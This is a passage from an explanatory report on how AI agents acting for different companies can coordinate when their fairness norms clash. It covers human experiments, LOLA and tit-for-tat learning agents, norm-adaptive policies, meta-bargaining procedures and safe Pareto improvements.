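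Late chat also helped, raising average earnings from 24.3 to 29.7 tokens per round. In the last ten rounds, those groups did not earn significantly less than the groups that had chatted early, and the difference in punishment was only marginally significant. Only 44% of the groups with a history of feuding reached an explicit agreement that lasted through the second half, compared with 88% of the others. Members of the feuding groups also deducted about twenty times as many points. Quarrelsome members may explain part of this gap, since they would have made both feuds and failed talks more likely.

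Koch and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about other people's norms from disagreement that remains once everyone knows those norms. They conclude that uncertainty caused most of the feuds, since talking prevented so many of them. The remaining disagreement still reduced earnings. About 80% of the early agreements called for less than full contributions, often as a compromise between the two rules, and the groups earned 87% of the maximum. Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval likewise found that chat combined with rewards produced full efficiency in groups with equal benefits but not in those with unequal benefits.

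Groups also kept more of their agreements when members could punish, 81% compared with 56% when they could not. But punishment can start by mistake. Koch and colleagues excluded one group from their analysis because a member believed she had to deduct a point to reach the next stage of the round. She stopped when the others explained the error in the chat.

### From people to software agents

The participants in these studies were mostly students, playing anonymously for small sums. Some of their behaviour may have no counterpart in software. For instance, *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation* found that people punished members with a different academic background more than members who shared theirs. An agent has no such loyalty unless it acquires one in training. Tests on language models are needed to establish whether the same options are obvious to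 them as to people. The difficulty of choosing between outcomes that the parties rank differently carries over more directly, since it comes from the payoffs.

Coordination between copies of one agent can be more or less reliable than coordination among people. Students in the same role chose differently, so some pairs matched by luck. Two copies of an agent that always insists on its own company's preferred plan will never match, which is worse than any result in the table of letter choices. Two copies that follow a rule such as "the company named first in the contract chooses" will always match. The experiment by Cooper and colleagues suggests that even an arbitrary difference between roles can be enough for coordination, provided both sides notice it.

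A company can also restore a copy of its agent from before a feud, which no one can do with a person. This would remove the agent's memory of the feud, but the companies' managers may still remember it and change the instructions they give their agents.

If each company could read the other agent's rules before the first meeting, the agents might not need early chat, and neither would have to infer the other's norm from its punishments. Without that access, they may have to exchange truthful messages instead. Disclosing payoffs can also change which standard the parties use, as it did in the lottery experiment when the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes. A company that expects to lose from such a change has a reason to keep its payoffs private.

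Binding agents to rules would help them keep agreements. People broke 44% of their agreements when nobody could punish them, while a correctly programmed agent could be unable to break one. But the same rigidity can prevent agents from reaching an agreement in the first place. In the model of Winter and colleagues, an agent strictly bound to its norm has a very large k, so the minimum share it accepts is close to everything the norm assigns to it. In the quiz example, the two sides would hold out for nearly €18 and nearly €10, which together exceed the €20 pot. The students were more flexible, and 61% of the pairings with different norms still ended in a deal. An agent bound to a single norm would need an additional rule for dealing with a counterpart that follows a different one.

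## Agents trained separately, and agents that can switch norms

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained agents meet, and then built agents with a rule for responding to a different norm. They trained two agents together until the pair cooperated, repeated the training many times, and froze the agents. They then measured how each agent did with its training partner (self-play) and with an agent from another training run (cross-play). Self-play resembles a company testing its agent in-house, while cross-play resembles deployment, where the agent meets one that somebody else trained.

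### Two ways to train a cooperative agent

Ordinary learning agents treat their counterpart's behaviour as fixed and adjust their own to earn more. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents usually end up defecting. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed LOLA, a method in which each agent anticipates how the other will learn.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, such as the weights of a neural network. An ordinary learner moves θ₁ in the direction ∇₁V₁, in which its own payoff rises fastest. A LOLA agent assumes that its counterpart is about to take an ordinary learning step of size η, and tries to maximise its own payoff after that step. It therefore changes θ₁ by

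δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ is the size of its own step. In the second term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how a change in the first agent's policy alters what the second agent will learn, and ∇₂V₁ describes how much that matters to the first agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that repays cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection makes cooperation the better choice for a learning counterpart. The second term therefore pushes LOLA agents towards this strategy, known as tit-for-tat.

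In Foerster and colleagues' version of the game, each agent scores −1 per round when both cooperate and −2 when both defect. After training, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the ordinary learners. The method requires the counterpart's payoffs and either its policy or an estimate of that policy from past play. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because they assume they can shape a naive learner and don't account for the counterpart shaping them.

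The other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, starts from a welfare function w that the developer chooses. Training produces a pair of cooperative policies that maximise w, and a punishment policy that minimises the counterpart's payoff. During play, the agent tracks the counterpart's debit, which is the amount the counterpart has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When the debit grows too large, the agent punishes for long enough to cancel the gain and then cooperates again.

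The original version of this method always used the utilitarian rule. Stastny and colleagues let the developer supply any welfare function, and tested the utilitarian rule and an inequity-averse one:

w = V₁ + V₂ − β × (average gap between the parties' recent rewards).

β sets the penalty for inequality. The researchers picked this function mainly because standard learning methods can maximise it. In the running example, if we measure the gap separately in each round, plan B scores 5 − 3β and plan S scores 4, so S scores higher under the inequity-averse rule whenever β is above 1/3.

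### Four games and a common score

The experiments used two games with one obvious way to cooperate and two with competing ways.

| Game | Competing cooperative outcomes | Temptation to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | No | Yes |
| Coin Game | No | Yes |
| Repeated running example | Yes | No |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players take every coin they can, they average zero, so cooperation means leaving the other player's coins alone. Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents learned to take coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% if they had to estimate each other's policies.

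Stastny and colleagues designed the asymmetric version to add a bargaining problem. Two coins appear at once, a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one player benefits more than the other. Only the player whose colour matches the Disagreement coin can take it. The players' total payoff is highest if they always collect the Cooperation coin. A rule based on both total payoff and equality lets the less favoured player occasionally take a Disagreement coin without retaliation.

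Payoffs in these games are on different scales, and ranking results by a single welfare function would prejudge the dispute. The researchers therefore score an outcome under each welfare function in the experiment and keep the highest result:

score = max over w of [w(outcome) − w(disagreement)] / [best possible w − w(disagreement)].

In the running example, plans B and S each score 1, because B is the best outcome under the utilitarian rule and S is the best under the inequity-averse rule. A mismatch scores 0. The score measures whether the agents coordinated but not whose preferred plan they chose, so an agent that always accepts its counterpart's preferred plan can also score 1.

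### Results in the running example

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from different training runs all cooperated with one another, but the running example gave a very different result. The exact payoffs below come from the earlier working draft by Stastny and colleagues, which used 40 training runs. The last column shows the share of matched rounds, which is (V₁ + 2V₂)/6 because every matched round adds 6 to V₁ + 2V₂, whichever plan the agents choose, and every mismatch adds 0.

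| Method | Pairing | First company | Second company | Rounds matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Same run | 2.69 | 1.34 | 90% |
| LOLA | Different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 | 45% |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian | Same run | 3.97 | 1.01 | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian | Different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | Same run | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | Different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
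| Tit-for-tat, one of each | Different runs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

The LOLA pairs mostly settled into always choosing B, always choosing S, or alternating between them. These are the outcomes that the utilitarian, inequity-averse and Nash rules recommend, although nobody had given the agents a welfare function. Two companies could therefore use the same code and settings and still end up with agents that follow different norms.

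In cross-play, the LOLA agents earned payoffs of 1.30 and 0.70, close to the 4/3 and 2/3 that the companies would expect if both agents randomised in equilibrium. Retaliation may have contributed to these low payoffs, because a LOLA agent that has learned to punish departures from one pattern will punish a partner that follows another. According to Stastny and colleagues, the LOLA agents would have had the same trouble in the symmetric version of the game, even though a fair coin would solve it.

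Training for longer might not have helped. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* shows that when agents learn independently with some noise, the learning process selects the equilibrium, and more data, larger networks or more training time won't change the selection. The process favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a game with two plans, each party would lose something by departing alone from either plan, and the risk-dominant plan is the one for which the product of these losses is larger. In the lopsided game, the products are 15 × 10 = 150 for X and 1 × 11 = 11 for Y, so such learners would tend towards X, the reasonable plan. In the running example, both products are 4, so neither plan has an advantage. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that the outcome for language models similarly depended on the training run, with each run settling on one of two possible equilibria.

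The tit-for-tat results separate two causes of failure. Agents with the same welfare function failed in at most 3% of rounds because of differences between training runs, while agents with different welfare functions failed in every round.

However, the researchers discarded some runs, which improved the results for same-norm pairs. In the running example, they left out the utilitarian agents that learned to play S instead of B. A developer who skipped that check could deploy an agent whose norm differs from the one the developer specified.

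The evidence from LOLA in the Asymmetric Coin Game is weaker. Nearly all the LOLA agents there leaned towards equality, and the researchers labelled some of them utilitarian because of small differences. As one would expect, the labels had little bearing on how often the agents failed in cross-play.

### Why the agents could not recover

Stastny and colleagues identify two faults in the tit-for-tat agents, and both follow from how the agents calculate the debit.

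In the running example, the agents have no way to react to a mismatch. Suppose the first company's agent is utilitarian and expects both agents to play B, which would give the second company 1. The second company's agent plays S instead and earns 0. Because it lost 1 by deviating, its debit is negative, and the first agent does not punish it. The first agent also has no other policy to try, so it plays B again, and the mismatch continues indefinitely.

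In the Asymmetric Coin Game, an inequity-averse agent on the less favoured side sometimes takes a Disagreement coin, as its norm allows. A utilitarian counterpart mistakes the resulting gain for cheating and punishes the agent. When the two norms clashed, the average score was only 0.12.

When the players swapped norms, the score was 0.92. This is probably because a utilitarian agent on the less favoured side doesn't take the Disagreement coins, so its inequity-averse counterpart has nothing to punish. If so, agents with different norms clash badly only when each claims more under its own norm than the other's norm allows. Similarly, in the quiz experiment with students in Leipzig, two people with different views of fairness could still agree if their minimum claims fitted within the pot.

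### Agents with more than one norm

A norm-adaptive policy can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Stastny and colleagues built a simple version by giving the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one.

1. Pick a welfare function from the set, at random or in order of preference, and play the cooperative policy for it.
2. If the counterpart departs from that policy, check whether its behaviour fits another welfare function.
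3. If it does, draw again from the set and continue with the new choice.
4. If it fits none of them, treat the departure as defection and punish it as before.

The agent looks for a different norm before it considers punishment, so it doesn't mistake a fair-minded counterpart for a cheat.

Suppose both companies in the running example use such agents, and both agents accept either the utilitarian or the inequity-averse rule. A meeting between them might go like this.

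| Round | First company's agent | Second company's agent | Payoffs | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utilitarian, plays B | Inequity-averse, plays S | 0, 0 | Both draw again |
| 2 | Inequity-averse, plays S | Utilitarian, plays B | 0, 0 | Both draw again |
| 3 | Inequity-averse, plays S | Inequity-averse, plays S | 2, 2 | Both keep their norm |
| 4 | Inequity-averse, plays S | Inequity-averse, plays S | 2, 2 | Both keep their norm |

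In round 2, each agent tries to accommodate the other, so they fail to match again. The same thing happened in the experiments with unequal payoffs when both students gave way. If each agent instead picks either norm with probability 1/2 after each failure, they match half the time, and a meeting that starts with a mismatch loses two rounds on average. With the discount factor of 0.96 that the researchers used in training, such a meeting loses about 8% of the value of a long relationship, while agents with fixed, clashing norms would lose all of it.

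The agents can coordinate even if only one of them can switch norms. If the second company's agent accepts only the inequity-averse rule, the first company's agent has an even chance of drawing that rule after each mismatch, and then stays with it. In the researchers' tests on the running example, coordination failed only when the agents had no acceptable welfare function in common.

The Asymmetric Coin Game gave a similar result. The table shows the average cross-play scores.

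| First player accepts | Second player: utilitarian only | Second player: inequity-averse only | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the clash that scored 0.12, making the second player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91.

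The check for a different norm also creates a loophole in this game. A selfish player could take Disagreement coins exactly as often as the inequity-averse rule allows. It would then behave just like a player that sincerely follows the rule, so a flexible counterpart would adapt to it instead of punishing it. The damage is limited, because the player can take no more than an impartial welfare function would give it.

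### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent usually ends up with the outcome that favors its inflexible counterpart. If the first company's agent accepts both rules and the second company's accepts only the inequity-averse one, they will always end up with S, and the first company will get 2 instead of 4.

In their working draft, Stastny and colleagues calculated what each company would get in the running example for every combination of accepted rules. In this version, the agents announce their sets of accepted rules before play and draw at random from the rules they share.

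| First company accepts | Second company: utilitarian only | Second company: inequity-averse only | Second company: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Either | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both companies accept either rule, they get 3 and 1.5, the same as with a fair coin. But this is not an equilibrium, because the first company could get 4 by accepting only the utilitarian rule, and the second could get 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse rule.

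According to the published paper, replacing a single-norm agent with a flexible one never makes either party worse off. In the table, this holds against a counterpart with a fixed norm but not against a flexible one. A utilitarian first company drops from 4 to 3 when it becomes flexible against a flexible counterpart.

Flexibility has no such drawback in pure coordination, where both parties value the two plans equally. An agent that accepts either plan always gets the full payoff, whatever the other accepts.

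A company gains more from insisting on its preferred rule when fewer other agents do the same. If the second company's agent accepts only its own preferred rule with probability c, and otherwise accepts both, the first company expects 4(1 − c) from insisting on the utilitarian rule and 3 − c from accepting either. Insisting is therefore better only if c is below 1/3, and the second company's threshold is the same. If both companies insist one third of the time, neither gains by changing, and their agents clash in one meeting out of nine. The first company then expects 8/3 and the second 4/3, twice what they would get in the original game if both agents randomised between B and S. Being able to accept either rule can therefore benefit companies even if they exploit each other's flexibility whenever they can.

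A company can also exploit a flexible counterpart without refusing any norm. Suppose the second company's agent draws each rule with probability 1/2 after a mismatch, while the first company's agent draws the utilitarian rule 90% of the time. The agents still match half the time after each failure, so the first company loses no extra rounds, but nine out of ten matches are on B. If the second company responds by drawing the rule it prefers 90% of the time, the chance of a match falls to 18% per round, and the agents wait more than five rounds on average instead of two.

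#### Why better design cannot remove the trade-off

An appendix to the paper argues that any agent faces this trade-off when norms clash, however well its developer trains it. It starts from two equilibria of the repeated game, one in which both agents follow the B norm and one in which both follow the S norm. Suppose the first company deploys an agent that plays its side of the B equilibrium, and the second deploys one that plays its side of the S equilibrium.

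Because the S norm is an equilibrium, the first company cannot gain by playing the B policy while the second company's agent follows S. It therefore gets at most 2, its payoff under S. Likewise, the second company cannot gain by departing from the B norm, so it gets at most 1, its payoff under B. Each company thus gets no more than it would by accepting the other's norm. The paper states this limit for every combination of norms, but the argument proves it only when each party follows the norm it prefers.

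With payoffs capped at 2 and 1, V₁ + 2V₂ can be at most 4 out of a possible 6. The two agents can therefore match in at most two thirds of rounds, with later rounds weighted less. No message or opening can raise this limit as long as both policies belong to these equilibria.

The first company could do better by training an agent that switches to the S norm whenever the other agent follows it. The agents would then match on S, and the second company would get 2. But a second company that had accepted 1 under the B norm would now gain by switching to S, so B is no longer an equilibrium when the first company uses this flexible policy. Stastny and colleagues call such an agent exploitable for this reason.

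The two-thirds limit is only an upper bound, and agents can do much worse. The researchers prove that in many repeated games, some policies are perfect in self-play but disastrous in cross-play. Under these policies, each agent follows its norm until the other departs from it, then switches permanently to the action that most limits the other's payoff. In the running example, the first company's agent limits the second company to 1 by playing B forever, and the second company's agent limits the first to 2 by playing S forever. If both do this, both companies get nothing. Each agent's harshest punishment is also the plan it prefers, so an observer could not tell whether it was punishing the other agent or following its norm.

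#### Exploitation in later learning systems

Later work shows how easily an adaptable agent can be exploited. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a system called DUOS to discover its own learning rule. When DUOS played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a naive learner, both cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in only 16%. When the researchers replayed the encounters with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so its cooperation depended on how DUOS changed its behaviour over time and not just on DUOS's final policy.

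Developers can try to train agents to resist this, but results so far are mixed. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) trained two language models to be harder to exploit and tested them in a four-round negotiation over a pie of size 10. The Qwen model's exploitability fell from 1.5 to 0. The Gemma 4 model's rose from 0 to 2, partly because an earlier stage of fine-tuning had raised it to 3.

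### Loosening the assumptions

The 2021 agents knew their counterpart's payoffs, faced only one counterpart and chose from norms the researchers had written in advance. Work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes each of these assumptions, though usually one at a time.

The norm-adaptive agent decides whether its counterpart is following the utilitarian rule by calculating what that rule recommends. To do this, it needs to know both companies' payoffs. DUOS, however, sees only its own payoffs and both players' actions once training is over, and adapts between matches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, versions of DUOS from different training runs learned to cooperate much as identical copies did, with both players cooperating in almost every round by the end.

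The system had more trouble in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both go straight, they crash and get nothing. Like the running example, a single round of this game has two equilibria, and each player prefers a different one.

Lee and colleagues had DUOS play Chicken with the rule it had learned from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two competing systems, SHAPER and M-FOS, kept going straight, and DUOS mostly crashed into them instead of swerving, which would have earned it 1 per round. A version trained on Chicken scored higher in a tournament without SHAPER, 2.11 per round compared with 1.81. These results suggest that an agent can learn to play without information about its counterpart's payoffs and still fail against agents that hold out for the equilibrium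 that favors them.

Random switching takes much longer to produce agreement as more agents join. If ten agents each accept the same two norms and all draw again after every failure, they agree with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 512 rounds on average. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) instead uses a mediator, which finds a compromise by asking each agent only which direction it would like the outcome to move. In a test where ten agents had to choose positions in a formation, this method produced a balanced arrangement, as did the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. The mediator doesn't need the agents' payoffs, but the principals must first accept the mediator and its procedure.

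The list of norms is harder to replace. An agent that knows two welfare functions will treat a counterpart that follows a third as a cheat. A longer list reduces this risk but slows random switching, since two agents that draw from the same ten equally likely norms need ten rounds on average to match. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving more weight to norms that the counterpart is likely to hold.

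*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) offers a way to estimate those weights. It studies agents that plan separately and may settle on different equilibria, for instance when one chases the other. Each agent keeps several hypotheses about its counterpart and gives less weight to those that don't fit what it observes. It can produce varied hypotheses by searching for an equilibrium several times. It can generally recover from a wrong guess if at least one hypothesis matches the counterpart's behaviour. In a bargaining problem, an agent could use this method to identify which norm it faces, but the agents would still have to decide which of them should adapt.

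A developer may also be able to adjust a norm without training a separate policy for it. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) describes a model that proposes agreements. After training, users can change a single setting that controls how strongly its proposals follow normative constraints. Following the constraints reduced joint welfare by 1–3% compared with the Nash rule. The model advises on a whole agreement, whereas two companies with separate agents could choose different settings.

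## Procedures for settling a disagreement about norms

Flexible agents coordinate only if they share an acceptable norm, and each company has a reason to keep its list of acceptable norms short. Two companies that can't agree on a norm might still agree on a procedure for choosing one, just as people who disagree about a debt may agree on a court to settle it.

Torges objects that choosing a procedure is a second bargaining problem, because any procedure will lead to an outcome that suits one side better than the other. Bargaining over the procedure can therefore fail in the same way as bargaining over the norms. If the agents look for a procedure to choose the procedure, they face a third bargaining problem, and so on without end.

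In the running example, a fair coin toss could settle the disagreement, but each company expects less from the toss than from its own preferred plan, so each can reject it for the same reason that it rejects the other's plan. Torges doubts that greater intelligence would help the agents, because training may already have given them strong preferences between bargaining rules.

### Bargaining over the rule

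Economists have studied such disputes as meta-bargaining, in which the parties negotiate by naming bargaining rules. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) started the field, and Kıbrıs also describes the procedure.

1. Each party names a bargaining rule and demands the payoff that the rule gives it.
2. If both demands can be met together, each party gets what it demanded.
3. If not, the parties strike out every outcome that gives either of them more than it demanded. They apply the same two rules to the outcomes that remain, and repeat.

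The earlier example of a supplier who can handle at most half of the projects shows why this favours the Nash rule. The Nash rule gives the companies 3 and 1.5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 3.43 and 1.29. Suppose each company names the rule that gives it more.

| Round | First company's demand (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Second company's demand (Nash) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.43 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 1.50 |
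| 3 | 3.10 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 3.05 | 1.50 |
| Limit | 3.00 | 1.50 |

After round 1, the most the first company can get falls from 4 to 3.43. This lowers its demand under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and the same happens in every later round. The Nash rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so removing outcomes it did not select does not change the second company's demand.

If both companies named the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the second would get 1.29 and could raise this to 1.5 by switching to Nash. If both named Nash, neither would gain by switching. Van Damme proves that the Nash rule is the only one that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

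The result depends heavily on step 3, which removes outcomes that nobody was going to get. Removing them can change the solution under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule but not under the Nash rule. A company that rejects independence of irrelevant alternatives as a principle of fairness has an equally good reason to reject the procedure.

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* also limits which rules a party can name. A rule must be Pareto-optimal, symmetric and independent of the units of payoff, and it must never hurt a party when its counterpart becomes more risk-averse. This excludes the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, which both depend on units. In the running example, every remaining rule selects the fair coin. The procedure therefore ends at once with payoffs of 3 and 1.5, but only because it excludes the two rules the companies were arguing about.

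Trockel's *A Universal Meta Bargaining Realization of the Nash Solution* removes this restriction. Any number of parties can name any bargaining rule, and the result still supports the Nash rule. A utilitarian company and an egalitarian one could both take part, but each would first have to accept a procedure that favours a rule neither believes in.

### Rival procedures

Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, points out that van Damme's procedure can produce outcomes that are not Pareto-optimal. In the supplier example, this happens if each company names the rule that suits the other. The first then demands 3 and the second demands 1.29. The demands are compatible, so each company gets what it demanded, although the first could have had 3.43 without the second getting less. Naeve-Steinweg's modified procedure avoids this problem and still supports the Nash rule.

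Other changes to the procedure lead to different winning rules. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), the economist Youngsub Chun altered van Damme's procedure in 1988 so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is optimal. Chun's version can also miss Pareto-optimal outcomes, and in a repaired version the same rule is again optimal. Naeve-Steinweg's 1997 working paper, *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, changes Chun's procedure in another way, and only the egalitarian rule is then an equilibrium in every problem.

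The table shows what the companies get when both name the winning rule.

| Procedure | Winning rule | Running example | Supplier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's | Nash | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 |
| Chun's | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3, 1.5 | 3.43, 1.29 |
| Naeve-Steinweg's variant of Chun's | Egalitarian | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

In the supplier example, the first company gains 0.43 and the second loses 0.21 if they use Chun's procedure instead of van Damme's. The same amounts were at stake in their disagreement about the rules. This is strong evidence for the regress objection, since a company that knows the theory can support its favourite rule by proposing the matching procedure.

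Other procedures aim at a compromise. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes one that raises the disagreement point in stages until it reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome. One way to do this is to guarantee each company the smaller of its payoffs under the two proposals. In the supplier example, the guarantees would be 3 for the first company and 1.29 for the second. Both rules divide what is left in the same way, giving payoffs of 3.21 and 1.39, halfway between the two proposals. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) describes another method, based on concessions. The companies could also disagree about which procedure to use, because the second company gets more under van Damme's procedure than under the staged compromise.

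Small details of a negotiation can matter just as much. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) analyses a four-stage negotiation.

1. Both parties claim a payoff.
2. Each commits itself to a probability of walking away if it faces an ultimatum. The party with the lower probability becomes the leader.
3. The leader proposes a compromise, within limits on how far claims can be revised.
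4. The other party accepts, or insists on its original claim and risks the leader walking away.

The equilibrium is the Nash outcome if the parties can't revise their claims, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome if they can revise them without limit. In the earlier example of a pie shared by a risk-neutral agent and a risk-averse one, the risk-neutral agent's share is 0.667 under the Nash outcome and 0.618 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

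Without revisions, the outcome depends on how much risk of no deal each agent will accept to hold out for its claim. Suppose a risk-neutral agent claims 0.9 of the pie, and a risk-averse agent, whose payoff is the square root of its share, claims half. The risk-neutral agent would accept up to a 44% chance of no deal to avoid settling for half (1 − 0.5/0.9). The risk-averse agent would accept up to 55% to avoid settling for a tenth (1 − √0.1/√0.5). The risk-averse agent can therefore hold out more firmly, and the risk-neutral agent does better to claim less. The two are equally firm when each claims its share under the Nash rule. With unlimited revisions, a large opening claim does no harm, so both agents claim everything and then give up the same proportion.

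Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn treat the limits on revision as beyond the parties' control, but they note that a principal may write such limits into its negotiator's mandate. They also find that, in equilibrium, a negotiator gains from more freedom to revise its own claims. Two companies setting up AI agents would choose these limits themselves, and each would have a view about what they should be.

Researchers have looked for procedures that lead to particular bargaining rules since Nash's work in 1953, and the search continues (see the survey by Serrano, 2020). They have developed many, and a company can find one to suit most positions.

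### How far the regress goes

The regress objection shows that moving to a procedure doesn't guarantee agreement, but the move can still make agreement easier, because the stakes can shrink at each step. In the running example, a company gains on average by holding out for its own plan only if the other gives in more than half the time. Suppose the companies in the supplier example have narrowed their dispute to van Damme's procedure against Chun's. The first then gains on average by holding out for Chun's only if the second gives in with a chance above 7/8, and the second gains by holding out for van Damme's only if the first gives in with a chance above 6/7. Both have much less reason to risk the whole deal.

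However, this works only if both companies limit themselves to procedures with moderate results. The first company could also propose that the company named first in the contract decides, which would bring back the original dispute in full.

Torges considers the possibility that advanced agents will resolve such a disagreement by working out together which axioms a fair rule should meet, or at least which ones both sides can accept. In the running example, this could settle the dispute if both agents concluded that the companies' payoffs share no common unit, which would leave the fair coin as the only option. Otherwise they would still have to choose between the larger total and the more equal division.

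In the supplier example, discussion would help the agents trace their disagreement to the conflict between independence of irrelevant alternatives and individual monotonicity, but would not resolve it. Each could also work out which axiom pays its company more. They might then keep disagreeing, like the business students who read the same evidence about a road accident and predicted different rulings. Torges warns that AI development may not favour agents that reason in this cooperative way. Training that rewards an agent for its own company's profits could instead teach it to argue for profitable axioms.

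### Making failure less costly

Another approach leaves the disagreement unresolved but reduces the harm it does. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed it in 2022 for principals who send agents to play a game for them. In this approach, called a safe Pareto improvement, the principals change their agents' instructions so that every principal does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the agents would have played, and at least one sometimes does better.

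The word "safe" means that no one has to predict what the agents will do. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who must decide whether Alice and Bob will play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, which has several equilibria. A safe improvement avoids the need to predict their play by linking each possible outcome of the old game to an outcome of the new one that is at least as good for both players.

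Suppose two countries' agents would go to war over a territory. The countries can instruct them to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Each country is then as likely to get the territory as it would be by fighting, and both avoid the destruction.

The companies in the running example could do something similar. Their agents would choose between B and S as before, but a mismatch would trigger a lottery in which B, S and failure each have a probability of one third. This lottery gives the first company (4 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2 on average and the second (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1. If the agents randomise as in the mixed equilibrium, they mismatch with probability 5/9, so adding the lottery raises the companies' expected payoffs from 1.33 and 0.67 to 2.44 and 1.22.

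This calculation assumes that the agents behave as though a mismatch still earned nothing. If they take the lottery into account, the first company loses nothing when its agent insists on B, because a mismatch and plan S both give it 2. The second company likewise loses nothing when its agent insists on S. Both agents would then insist every time, and the companies would always get 2 and 1. That is better than nothing, but worse than the 3 and 1.5 they would earn if, without the lottery, their agents took turns.

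Oesterheld and Conitzer's method needs some guarantee that the new instructions won't change how the agents bargain. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states one such assumption, which is that agents will play two games in corresponding ways if the games have the same structure apart from the names of the actions, and neither contains an action that is always worse than another. Principals could then give their agents a game that looks like the original but leads to better real outcomes when bargaining fails.

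### What renegotiation can guarantee

Choosing a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) can restart the argument. The companies could replace a mismatch with plan B, plan S or a coin toss. Each is better for both companies than nothing, but the companies rank them differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it is a case of the regress objection.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. In its model, each principal submits a computer program that can read the other's code before it acts. Each principal chooses the program with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about the other program. Those beliefs can be wrong, so the two programs may still clash.

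In one example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Each principal may submit a program that always names that principal's favourite slot, expecting the other to give way. A more careful principal would add a renegotiation step, so that both programs switch to slot 3 if they would otherwise name different slots.

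The full procedure allows for principals who don't agree on the replacement.

1. Each program works out what the two default programs, the ones without renegotiation, would do. If the result is Pareto-optimal, it stands.
2. If it isn't, each program lists the improvements it would accept. The list can depend on the other program's code.
3. If the lists overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both. If they don't overlap, the defaults go ahead.

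DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each principal can extend its list without expecting to lose by doing so, until each is sure of at least its lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal outcome. This pair of lowest payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum. In the running example, the first company's lowest Pareto-optimal payoff is 2, from S, and the second's is 1, from B, so the bound is (2, 1). The lottery with three equal chances meets this bound exactly.

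Neither company risks anything, even if both are as stubborn as possible. In that case, the first accepts any outcome that gives it at least 2 and the second exactly 1, and the second accepts any outcome that gives it at least 1 and the first exactly 2. The lists have only (2, 1) in common, so the companies get that instead of nothing. By adding (2, 1) to its list, the first company hasn't offered the second anything better than plan B, so the second has no new reason to refuse B. If the first had also listed the coin toss, the second could have removed B from its own list in the hope of getting 1.5.

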